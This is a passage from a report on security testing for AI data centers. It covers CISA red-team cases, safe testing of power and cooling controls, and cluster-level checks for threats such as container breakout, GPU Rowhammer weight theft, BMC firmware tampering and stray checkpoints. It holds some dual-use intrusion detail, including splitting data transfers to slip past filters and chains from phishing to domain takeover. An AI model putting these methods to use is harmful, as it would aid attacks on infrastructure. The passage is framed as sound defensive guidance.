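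The testers got past that problem when one employee fell for a phishing email. They then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts in it had broad administrator privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The testers then took control of the whole domain and reached some of the agency's most valuable servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

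The red team also followed the agency's network connections into other federal organizations and got onto a computer at one of them. CISA notes that ordinary tests and audits rarely cover these connections, partly because of who owns the networks and what the legal agreements allow. An AI company has similar connections to cloud providers, landlords and equipment suppliers, and its testers will face the same difficulty.

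For five months the agency's security operations center, the staff who watch for intruders, took no action against the testers, although it had chances to. A bug caused one of the testers' tools to send out eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. Security software quarantined several other tools, but reviewing its alerts was not always part of the daily routine.

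The agency's system administrators spent weeks investigating odd behavior on the Unix servers, but the security staff never heard about it. The testers watched the administrators search, then reinstalled their own software elsewhere. When other staff discussed investigations, they used accounts on the network that the testers controlled.

The defenders were used to catching their agency's own red team, which relied on particular methods. CISA's testers used different ones and evaded nearly all detection. When the defenders identified one tool and wrote rules to find similar ones, they caught several closely related tools but missed six other families. The case supports the Bank of England's advice to change testers between tests.

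### A back door left by earlier testers

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of an infrastructure operator. CISA's testers emailed 13 of the operator's employees, and one ran the malicious files they sent. A security product that the testers didn't know about blocked the attack and raised an alert, but nobody read the alert. The testers then scanned the operator's internet-facing computers and found a working back door on a web server. Someone had probably left it there while taking part in a program that invited outsiders to look for flaws.

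The operator's security staff had warned management about the outdated software on that server, and management had accepted the risk. After an outsider exploited the flaw, the operator installed a filter in front of the server but set it to monitor traffic without blocking it. A follow-up test would have shown that the fix didn't work.

Once inside, the testers found a shared drive with the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users. It contained 61 private keys, which serve as passwords for logging in to servers. Two of the accounts these keys opened had full control of hundreds of machines. About two weeks after getting in, the testers also controlled the Windows domain.

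This time the defenders fought back, but only after CISA judged the back door dangerous enough to officially notify the operator. Over several weeks of hunting, they cut off much of the testers' access, leaving them only four machines. The testers had to spend much of their time rebuilding their position. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would only watch, so that the test could continue.

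To remove the testers from one management server, the defenders would have had to shut it down, and hundreds of systems depended on it. An AI company could face the same problem with the software that schedules work on its cluster.

The testers also tried to reach the operator's industrial equipment but found no path to the network it was on. They did get into a database that collects readings from the equipment and feeds the dashboards managers use to make decisions, and they could have altered the data. They also logged in to an alarm-monitoring screen but had too little time left to explore it. In a data center, false temperature readings could lead staff to shut down a healthy hall or keep an overheating one running.

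When these testers set off alarms on purpose, the operator did only slightly better than the one in 2022. A filter probably blocked the testers' first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data, but they got it through by splitting it into 100-megabyte blocks. The defenders isolated the computer hours later.

A limit on the size of each transfer therefore gives little protection, because a thief could send Larch's two-terabyte dummy file in 20,000 such pieces. RAND recommends limiting how fast data can leave the weight store, which would slow the thief down however small the pieces were.

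In another exercise, the testers created new accounts with the highest privileges, and no alert appeared because someone had switched it off. The operator turned the alert back on, and it appeared when the testers repeated the action.

### Two organizations attacked at once

CISA's next red-team advisory, published in August 2026, covered two simultaneous tests, one of a government organization and one of a water utility. CISA used nearly identical methods against both, according to *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) by WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing threat information.

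At the government organization, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. They then took control of the domain, the targeted business systems and cloud email. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they also recorded keystrokes and screens on the security staff's computers to check whether anyone had detected them, and that nobody had.

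The security software did detect the testers' activity, but its low- and medium-severity alerts got lost among thousands of false alarms, some rated more urgent. The organization had several security teams using different products, and none could see the others' alerts. Analysts looked at one alert that the testers had caused, couldn't work out who owned the server or what it did, and closed the case as a false alarm.

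At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*). Because this shut the testers out, CISA switched to an assumed breach, in which the utility gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had caught them.

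The utility did much worse after that. The testers found a readable password in a configuration file, took over the domain and gained access to every employee's email. They also reached a gateway computer leading to the control network, where the defenders detected them again and isolated the computer. The testers' software had already failed to run there because the gateway had no outbound internet connection.

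The utility was very good at catching intruders at the start of the test and at the edge of the control network, but its inner defenses were weak. The assumed breach exposed that weakness. If CISA had stopped after the defenders' early success, the utility might have concluded that it was safe.

The two simultaneous tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the public record, but their conditions weren't identical. Employees at the government organization received emails from a colleague's address, which are harder to distrust. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting its defenders act quickly, not to a bigger budget. This explanation fits the facts, but WaterISAC is an industry body with a reason to like the result.

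Neither organization applied its cloud access rules to software accounts, which programs use to read mail or files without a person logging in. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), CISA's red team has never seen an organization use the control that would have closed this gap. Neither organization had a procedure for canceling stolen login tokens.

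### The five tests side by side

| Organization | First way in | Time before defenders responded | What the testers reached | What stopped or slowed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, tested 2022 | Phishing | No response in the covert phase | Domain, and workstations connected to the target systems | A login prompt and lack of time |
| Federal agency, tested 2023 | Unpatched server, and separately phishing | Five months, until CISA told the security staff | Domain, most valuable servers, a computer at a partner organization | A lack of Windows passwords, for a while |
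| Infrastructure operator, advisory of November 2024 | Back door from earlier testing | Until CISA reported the flaw | Domain, some business systems, an alarm-monitoring screen | Defenders who cut access to four machines, and no path to the industrial equipment |
| Government organization, advisory of August 2026 | Default passwords, then phishing | No response | Domain, business systems, cloud email | Nothing that CISA reported |
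| Water utility, advisory of August 2026 | Phishing, then access from the utility | 2 to 20 minutes | Domain, business systems, cloud email, a gateway to the control network | Quick isolation, at the start and at the gateway |

The red teams compromised the domain at all five organizations. These published cases are typical, since CISA says that most of its red-team tests get this far and that few defenders can secure and monitor a domain quickly.

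In every case, testers found passwords or keys in files they could read. Stronger passwords would have made little difference. The testers failed to crack any of 610 service-account passwords at the 2022 operator or 115 at the one in the November 2024 advisory, but still took over both domains. Searching shared drives and scripts for stored passwords would help more, and a company can do that itself before it pays for a red team.

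The red teams also often targeted software that controls many computers at once. CISA and Paganini both relay advice to protect such systems as closely as an organization's most valuable ones. In an AI data center, such systems would include the job scheduler, the software that installs updates across the cluster, and the network of baseboard management controllers.

The organizations missed the testers for different reasons, and these need different remedies. The 2022 operator mostly lacked monitoring that could detect them. The federal agency, the operator in the November 2024 advisory and the government organization in 2026 had software that raised alerts, but nobody acted on some of the important ones. Buying more detection tools could make the second problem worse by adding more alerts.

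Poor logs make it harder to find out what happened in an intrusion. The federal agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so after a five-month intrusion it could have lost the evidence of how the intruder got in. Poor logs also weaken a "threat hunt", in which specialists search a network for signs of real intruders instead of attacking it. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard carried out a threat hunt at an infrastructure organization and found no sign of an attacker, but the reliability of that finding depends on the organization's logs.

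The barrier between office and control networks held up better than most defenses. Teams in two of the tests made serious attempts to cross it, and neither got control of any equipment. One team found no path across, and alert defenders stopped the other at a gateway that office computers could still reach. Two attempts are too few to show that such barriers usually work, and the testers in the November 2024 case say they were short of time.

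### Would an AI company do better?

AI companies employ some of the best software engineers in the world and would probably avoid a few of these mistakes, such as leaving default passwords on a public application for long. But good engineers don't guarantee patched servers, since OpenAI's internal hunt in September 2026 also found machines missing fixes that its engineers had approved.

The 2022 operator is probably the best comparison. CISA considered its security mature. It paid for regular penetration tests and fixed what they found, and its outer defenses were good enough that the testers gave up trying to breach them. The testers still took over its domain after at most three employees opened a malicious file. Skill at building systems does little to stop employees from being deceived this way.

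Some of the details won't apply to AI clusters, which run mainly on Linux and may not depend on a Windows domain. The shared drive in the November 2024 case is more relevant. Research clusters often keep everyone's personal folders on shared storage so that people can work from any machine, and one careless setting could expose hundreds of researchers' keys. Larch's testers should look for this in their first week inside.

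An AI company may also find it harder to copy what the water utility did well. A utility's computers do much the same thing every day, but AI researchers run new code and move large datasets all the time, so unfamiliar activity is normal. The weight store is an exception because few people or programs have a good reason to copy from it. The company could treat any unfamiliar transfer from it as an emergency.

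These five cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Four of the organizations volunteered, which suggests that they cared about security more than most, and this would make the rate look too low. CISA also chose which tests to write up, with the organizations' cooperation, and a dramatic failure makes a more useful lesson than an uneventful success, which would make the rate look too high. CISA hasn't published results for all its tests, so readers can't tell which bias is stronger.

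The cases show that skilled testers, given about three to five months, can get deep into large organizations using mostly familiar methods. They are weaker evidence of how well those organizations could defend against a state's best hackers, who wouldn't have told the victim about the flaw they used to get in.

### Fewer people to run the tests

CISA's capacity to continue this work is uncertain. In early 2025, news outlets reported that contractors, including members of its red teams, had left. According to Starks, CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team. Both could be true, since contractors aren't employees, and CISA's reply leaves unclear how many testers remained. The August 2026 advisory shows that the program has survived in some form, but it came 21 months after the previous one, and Starks describes such reports as rare.

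The Pentagon was already having trouble keeping testers in the mid-2010s. Its operational test office checks whether weapons and military networks work under realistic conditions, and reports to Congress every year. The office warned at the time that determined attackers could probably get a foothold in most military networks and disrupt important missions. It also reported that demand for red teams had more than doubled in three years, while private companies and the military's own new cyber units were hiring away red team members.

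In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. The red teams belong to the military services and other defense agencies, so the order cut the staff who oversee the tests and report the findings to Congress. Even if the red teams carry out as many attacks as before, fewer people will check whether the attacks were realistic and whether anyone fixed the flaws.

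An AI company that wants testers with government experience will compete with CISA and the Pentagon for the same small group of people. It can offer much higher salaries, so it may hire the testers it needs and leave the government teams even shorter of staff.

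## Can power and cooling controls be tested without causing an outage?

CISA's red teams never got control of any industrial equipment, so their results show little about what an intruder could do with a site's chillers, pumps and circuit breakers. An AI company needs to find this out by testing the equipment before the site opens, during planned shutdowns or on copies of it, because it can't switch things off in a running hall.

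Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out operational technology (OT) such as power and cooling controls, and other guidance doesn't cover it well. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. It also concluded that OT deserves more protection when the attacker may be a capable state.

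### Minutes to overheat

A chiller plant supplies cold water to the units that cool the air and the units that cool the liquid running past the chips. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) explains that the same electrical system powers the computers and the cooling. A power failure can therefore quickly cause a cooling failure.

AI racks also produce far more heat than ordinary ones. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) puts a training rack at 30 to 50 kilowatts, five to seven times the load of a traditional rack. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, a 40-kilowatt rack with 100 liters of water in its share of the cooling loop will warm that water by about 1°C every ten seconds, or 20°C in three and a half minutes. A reserve tank of cold water would slow the warming. Chips slow down or shut off when they get too hot, so the most likely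 loss is a halted training run rather than damaged hardware. But the water utility that did well in CISA's test took between 2 and 20 minutes to isolate a computer, which might be too slow at this site.

Training also puts an unusual strain on the power supply. Thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results. A site's demand can therefore change by tens of megawatts within seconds, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026).

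Data centers use uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) to switch their computers to batteries when grid voltage drops. On July 10, 2024, a faulty transmission line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 60 data centers moved to backup power, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The data centers' own controls disconnected them, not a utility, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. Some followed a "three strikes" rule, which kept them on backup power long after the fault had cleared.

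On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3,800 megawatts of load, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator (Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). The grid stayed stable, though operators had to lower the voltage. PJM is now considering rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

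These accidents showed that cautious settings, which protect each owner's equipment, can disturb a whole region when 60 owners use similar ones. A test of one site could easily miss this. The operator of a gigawatt campus should agree on any power test with its utility beforehand, because a mistake could remove two-thirds as much demand as the 2024 event did.

### What researchers have found in these controls

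Many suppliers log in remotely to diagnose a chiller or update a battery system. This saves a technician's visit but makes the site depend on the supplier's security. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers. The attackers took account and banking data, but Lee doesn't describe them using Bender's systems to log in to a customer's equipment.

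The largest public count of exposed equipment is in *State of CPS Security*, which the security company Claroty published in July 2026. It covers about 750,000 devices at some of the world's biggest data centers, including 174,577 that run power, cooling and other building services. Only 993 of these, about 0.6%, were directly on the internet (Claroty gives 0.4%, which doesn't match its own figures). But 18% were "one hop away", meaning next to a system that makes risky connections to the internet.

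| Equipment | Devices | Directly on the internet | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (20%) |
| Power distribution units, which feed the racks | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Heating, ventilation and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |

To attack a device one hop away, an intruder must first take over its neighbor, and a firewall may still block the next step. But an intruder who reaches the device may find it poorly protected. Claroty found that 88% of building management systems used insecure protocols, many of which can't verify who sent a command, and that 40% had outdated firmware.

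Claroty sells protection for this kind of equipment and chose the sample itself. It doesn't separate AI sites from other data centers, and it gives the number of building management systems as 39,335 in one place and 66,395 in another. The figures are good evidence that these weaknesses are common, but an operator can't reliably use them to estimate the risk at its own site.

The share affected also depends on whether organizations or devices are counted. Claroty reported that 75% of organizations had building management systems with flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Security Magazine, 2025). In the 2026 data center sample, only about 1% of building management devices had such a flaw. These figures can both be right, because an organization with hundreds of devices counts as affected even if only one has a flaw.

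Researchers have also found flaws in particular products. In May 2025, CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* warned of two flaws in equipment that connects power systems to a network. Each scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could have used them remotely to run unauthorized code or disable the device. Vertiv issued fixes, and CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws. In June 2026, Claroty, which had reported those flaws, described weaknesses in Vertiv cards and a widely used Trane cooling controller. Both makers offer updates, according to Facilities Dive. However, an operator may have to wait months before it can safely update a controller that is cooling a live hall.

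Attackers have recently tampered with cooling outside data centers. In October 2026, supermarkets in France and other European countries had to destroy food after hackers reportedly set refrigeration systems to temperatures as high as 50°C (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, 2026). A second wave of attacks reached at least nine countries. On November 5, CISA and four other US agencies warned that attackers could also hide the real temperature from operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

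The attacks show that someone is willing to do this on a large scale, although shop freezers and data center chillers are different machines and none of the reported victims was a data center. Owners also seem able to reduce their exposure quickly once they are worried enough, since the internet-scanning company Censys found 53% fewer of the affected controllers online by November 5.

### Why testers keep away from live equipment

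A controller that crashes during a test may leave a valve open or a pump stopped, so the crash can be more disruptive than one on an office computer, which can quickly restart. Some controllers are old or simple enough that even a routine scan can overload them.

Pen Test Partners' *You can pen test OT networks without breaking them* describes starting with the gentlest technique and trying a stronger one only if the device tolerates it. If it doesn't, the testers stop and look for another way. They are most careful when equipment is controlling a live process, and can do more during a shutdown, when a crash has far smaller consequences.

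Most researchers avoid the risk of an outage by testing away from the live environment or by building special tools, according to *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing*. Other industries that can't easily stop operating have reached similar conclusions. For example, the airport association ACI EUROPE has written guidance on testing baggage, lighting and fuel systems without disrupting flights.

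An AI company has six main alternatives to attacking live controls:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Flaws in the design, risky settings and suppliers with too much access | Whether the site matches its paperwork |
| Passive network monitoring | Which devices communicate on the live network, and with whom | Connections nobody used at the time, or how a device reacts to an attack |
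| Test during commissioning or maintenance | How the site's own equipment reacts to hostile commands | How it will react after later changes |
| Bench copy | Whether an attack works on that type of equipment, even a destructive attack | Whether an intruder could reach the real equipment |
| Digital simulation | How a failure might spread, in many different scenarios | Anything the model's builders left out or got wrong |
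| Tabletop exercise | Whether people know what to do and who decides | Whether the equipment does what they expect |

The first two work best together. At Larch, the invented site, the network diagram shows one remote connection, for the chiller supplier. Passive monitoring, in which a device copies traffic without sending any, reveals another that belongs to a contractor who left a year ago. The generator supplier connects only for an annual service, so three weeks of monitoring don't pick up its connection. The testers find it in the maintenance contract.

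### Breaking a copy

The best-known test on expendable equipment, Aurora, took place at Idaho National Laboratory in March 2007. Researchers used only digital commands to make a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator shake, smoke and break down, which showed that a cyberattack can destroy heavy machinery as well as switch it off.

The Aurora test, which wrecked a generator, matters to data centers because they often rely on rows of diesel generators for backup. But the researchers started with access to the controls, so the test didn't measure how hard it would be for an outsider to gain that access. It also didn't prove that a different model with different protection would fail. Few owners would destroy a generator to find out, but several could share the cost of testing a model they all use.

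Most bench tests are less violent. In Liberty Eclipse, an annual US exercise on Plum Island, New York, power companies defend systems that closely resemble their own against a red team led by an Idaho National Laboratory researcher. The attacks range from noisy and low-skilled to stealthy, with carefully engineered physical effects (Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*). For NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, built a power system with nearly 70 physical control devices for 16 teams to defend (Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*).

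Larch's owner could do something similar with one cooling controller, one pump and a spare battery unit. Its head of facilities believes that a shutdown command from the plant room would have worked. A bench test could show whether that type of controller accepts such a command, but not whether someone had changed the real controller's settings without recording it.

### Simulating a whole site

A test bench is too small to show how a problem in one hall spreads to the next. Engineers can study that with a digital twin, a detailed software model of a site. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), for example, uses digital twins for data center operations, including cooling. A security team could use such a model to estimate how fast a hall would heat up if half the pumps stopped, and repeat the calculation for hundreds of combinations of failures.

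The model's weakness is a lack of data to check it against. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) notes that detailed measurements of cooling power at AI sites are rarely public. Owners have their own measurements, but mostly from normal operation, and an attack would push the equipment into conditions nobody has recorded.

Models of data centers' electrical behavior have a poor record. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, examined about 33,000 megawatts of data center load. Grid models couldn't predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

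Solar farms had the same trouble in 2022, when a fault in West Texas caused about 1,700 megawatts of solar power to shut off unexpectedly. Idaho National Laboratory reports that even when models showed solar equipment staying connected through a fault, the installed settings had not always been checked against the model. A simulation is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for declaring a site safe.

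### Starting from the worst outcome

A large site has thousands of controllers, and no team can test them all. Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for choosing, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get in, and has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers name the few outcomes that the organization could not tolerate.
2. They trace the equipment, software, people and suppliers that each outcome depends on.
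3. They work out what access and knowledge an attacker would need to cause it.
4. They change the design so that the attack fails or does much less damage, preferably with a protection that no one can alter over a network.

Larch's owner decides that it could not tolerate losing all cooling for six months. The engineers discover that the main and backup cooling plants use the same model of controller and that one supplier's account can reach both. If each plant had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be only 1 in 10,000. That calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can use one flaw against both plants, because the failures are then not independent. Claroty makes the same point about operators who rely on redundant hardware for protection.

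The engineers give the supplier separate accounts that work only during scheduled maintenance and add a mechanical safety device that overrides the controllers. The testers now have to try to reach both plants from one account and check that the mechanical device works when a controller sends the wrong command.

This is a better use of their time than scanning every thermostat. But the engineers can only trace outcomes they think of, and people who know a plant well may have trouble imagining someone misusing it. The owner should invite a few outsiders to the first meeting, such as the former special forces operators who toured a data center with Harris and Harris. The method also assumes the attacker gets in, so the owner can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

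### GridEx, and who was missing

GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, involves no attacks on real equipment. NERC's information-sharing center runs it every two years. According to the SANS Institute, staff take part from their own workplaces, where they receive a planned series of messages about simulated events and practice their response.

The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, with a tabletop exercise for executives the next day. More than 370 organizations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They faced a simulated coordinated attack by a hostile state, and in one scenario drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear plant and a transformer station.

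Utilities can detect drones like these near their equipment, but federal airspace rules make them reluctant to stop a drone in flight. A NERC official told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to clarify which defenses are legal. It also called for better communication between grid coordinators and industry leaders in a large emergency (ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*).

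The organizers named gas, water and telecommunications among the other industries that took part. There appears to be no public record that data centers participated or featured in the scenario. That looks like a missed opportunity, since data centers had already dropped 1,500 megawatts of load at once in 2024 and dropped 3,800 megawatts eight months after the exercise. NERC plans the next GridEx for 2027. It could ask data center operators to work through who decides when several gigawatts of computers may reconnect to the grid after an attack.

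### The weeks before a site opens

The safest and most informative time to test the real equipment is after installation but before customers or training jobs depend on it. Builders already run power and cooling systems at this stage, often with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for the servers. Security testers could join them and send a false temperature reading, log in as a supplier or shut down a controller, then watch how the whole plant responds.

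Load banks don't fully reproduce the rapid power swings of a training job, so the owner should repeat some checks with real chips running a job it is willing to lose. Later changes to the site also make the results less reliable. The owner can test again during planned maintenance, one hall at a time, though a hall that shares controls with its neighbors may never be completely out of use.

Tight construction schedules make testing difficult. Builders finish data centers within about two years, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and testing comes last, when any earlier delay has used up the spare time. Grid companies may not require more testing, since NERC found that they lacked specific procedures for commissioning such large loads (EPRI).

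For Larch, whose 50,000 chips are worth $3 an hour each, a two-week delay would cost about $50 million in idle chips. A six-month outage, the shortest repair time that Harris and Harris heard on their visit, would cost about $650 million. On those figures alone, the delay pays for itself only if the tests and the resulting fixes reduce the chance of such an outage by about 8 percentage points, and many owners would doubt that they reduce it that much.

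The owner can get most of the benefit for much less. If Larch opens in ten equal stages and the tests delay only the first hall, the cost falls to about $5 million, and a reduction of less than 1 percentage point is enough. But before the first hall opens, the testers must examine any controls that the halls share, because any later test of them would put a live hall at risk. The owner should write those two weeks into the construction contract at the start, with a rule that the builder can't use them to catch up on late work.

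## How is the computing cluster itself tested?

Testers have more freedom with a computing cluster than with a chiller plant. A cluster contains thousands of nearly identical servers, so its owner can take a few out of service, let specialists attack them and apply the lessons to the rest. The similarity also helps attackers, because a flaw in one server probably exists in many others.

Each layer of the cluster has its own security claim, and testers can check most of these claims harmlessly:

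| Layer | Security claim | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler and containers | A job can reach only its own files and chips | Run an ordinary user's job and try to read a marked file that belongs to someone else |
| GPU drivers and memory | A program can't read or change another program's data | Fill the memory with a known pattern, end the job and have the next job look for it |
| BMCs and firmware | Only administrators can reach the controllers, and servers reject firmware their maker didn't sign | Try to connect from every other network, and offer a spare server unsigned firmware |
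| Network between chips | One customer can't read another's traffic | Send marked data between two chips and look for it elsewhere on the network |
| Stored checkpoints | Every copy is encrypted and on a list | Leave a dummy checkpoint in the wrong place and see whether anyone finds it |
| Confidential computing | Whoever runs the machine can't read the model | Request the decryption key from a computer that shouldn't get it |

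### Jobs that escape their containers

A job scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips. Many jobs run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and separate it from other programs. Containers on one server share an operating system, so a flaw in the shared software can let a job break out of its container. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker could then reach the server itself or the memory of a neighboring job. Some operators rent out fractions of a chip, so jobs from different customers can share one.

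The scheduler is a more valuable target, since whoever controls it can start a job on any server. Taking control of it hasn't always required much skill. According to RAND, hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left the control consoles of Kubernetes, a popular container scheduler, open to the internet without a password. RAND also cites flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, which let attackers compromise models and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These cases are from 2024 or earlier, but testers should still start by looking for open consoles because the check is quick and cheap.

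A test that tries known breakout flaws mostly shows whether the owner has installed the fixes, and it can't rule out unpublished flaws. The owner can learn more from an assumed-breach test, in which the testers start in control of one server. RAND's SL3 requires keeping model weights off machines that also run less secure software. If the company follows that rule, a breakout from an intern's experiment shouldn't lead straight to the weights.

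### Changing memory without permission

A GPU that doesn't clear its memory between jobs may leave one user's data readable by the next. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let one program read data from another's GPU memory. The pattern test in the table checks for this kind of leftover data with little effort.

Rowhammer attacks are much harder to test for. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, the rows next to it can lose charge and some of their bits can flip, which changes data the program had no permission to touch. Researchers discovered this in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, and *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to show it on NVIDIA GPUs. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then demonstrated stronger attacks.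 All three attacks worked on the same GPU model, the RTX A6000.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Worked with error correction on? | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Cut an AI model's accuracy by up to 80% |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Copied a language model's weights from GPU memory and took over the whole computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 (with error correction off) | Yes | Crashed the GPU about once an hour and gained control that an ordinary user should not have |

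NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. This makes the GPU up to 10% slower and uses about 6% of its memory. GPUBreach found that two cloud providers left it off by default. GPUThor flips so many bits that some errors are too large to repair. The GPU shuts down about ten milliseconds after detecting a double error, and GPUThor exploits that delay.

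NVIDIA told the GPUBreach team that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about its results in April 2026 and kept them confidential until August 25, when NVIDIA planned to publish a new notice.

These results don't show that a thief could do the same in a large training cluster. The researchers attacked workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Server GPUs for AI mostly use high-bandwidth memory, and the GPUBreach team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on those GPUs. But NVIDIA's notice suggests that several later generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable. AI researchers' workstations are a more immediate concern, since an intruder could use one to get into the cluster.

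Few companies could repeat this work, because it depends on months of studying undocumented hardware. They can more easily check whether anyone outside a small trusted group can run code on the GPUs that hold the weights, since all three attacks start with a program already running on the target. They can also check whether staff would notice a burst of memory errors, which is simpler than repeating the attacks. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, but a technician could easily blame a bad chip and replace it without telling the security team.

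### Beneath the operating system

Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) keep working when a server's operating system is off, so data center owners can't rely on security software on the server to monitor them. Guo and Tomlinson list published weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked login details, interfaces that give an outsider full remote access, and ways to move from the controller into the server. They don't report how common these weaknesses are, so owners can't use the list to estimate their risk.

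Testers first try to reach the controllers from everywhere that shouldn't have access, such as an office computer, a customer's container and the cooling contractor's laptop. They then look for default passwords and outdated firmware. They run actual attacks only on a spare server, because a firmware mistake can leave a machine unable to start.

To detect altered firmware, RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently comparing the installed versions with it. If the comparison relies on a compromised server's report of its own firmware, that report may be false. Testers should examine this weakness, and can put a harmless change into a spare server's firmware to see whether the check finds it.

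A customer who controls a whole rented server may be able to plant firmware that remains there for the next customer. To check for this, a tester can rent a server, change one harmless firmware setting, return the machine, and rent it again to see whether the operator's cleaning process restored the original setting.

### The links between chips

NVIDIA's NVLink carries traffic between GPUs within a rack. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) compares how two generations of NVIDIA chips protect this traffic. With Hopper, the older generation, one customer gets a whole group of connected GPUs and treats the links between them as private. With the newer Blackwell B300, several customers can share the links, each with a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

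The machine's operator still runs the software that manages the shared switches. A customer can verify that the GPUs are in protected mode and that the links look healthy from its side, but has to trust the operator to keep the switches working. Testers should therefore act as a disloyal switch administrator on a spare rack. Encryption may stop them from reading the data but not from cutting a link and halting a training job.

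Encryption on NVLink does not protect traffic between racks, which travels over a separate network. Testers can send marked data through each part of the cluster, record a sample of the traffic and search it for the mark. If they can read the mark, anyone who taps the same connection could read the data sent over it.

Traffic between buildings is even more exposed. The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't reveal the data. Testers can disable each device in turn on a bench copy of the link and confirm that the other still protects the traffic. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can be safe from the most capable states.

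### Forgotten checkpoints

A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and researchers may make temporary copies and forget them. RAND lists these stray copies among the ways a model could be stolen, because the security team may not know they exist. In a similar large leak in 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that gave more permission than intended.

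An owner can use dummy files to estimate how many stray checkpoint copies its searches miss. Suppose Larch's testers hide 20 dummy checkpoints around the site's storage. The security team's next search finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with 35 real checkpoints that nobody had listed. If the real ones are as easy to find as the dummies, there were about 50 in total, and about 15 are still missing. The estimate is too low if researchers stored their copies in odder places than the testers did.

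Testers should also alter a dummy checkpoint and try to restart a small training job from it. The job should fail to start, because the file no longer matches the digital fingerprint the cluster recorded when saving it. If it starts anyway, a saboteur could change a model by editing a checkpoint between one day's training and the next.

### What confidential computing promises

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are in use, even from whoever runs the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting weights, though RAND did not yet consider it ready for production in 2024.

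*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current design. The customer's software runs in encrypted memory that the server's operating system can't read. The connections from the processor to the GPUs, and among the GPUs, are also encrypted. Before the customer sends any secrets, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The customer can withhold the key to the weights until a check of this record, called attestation, succeeds.

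*CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and the hardware protects them only by controlling which programs may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow the chip too much, because the chip rereads the weights at every step.

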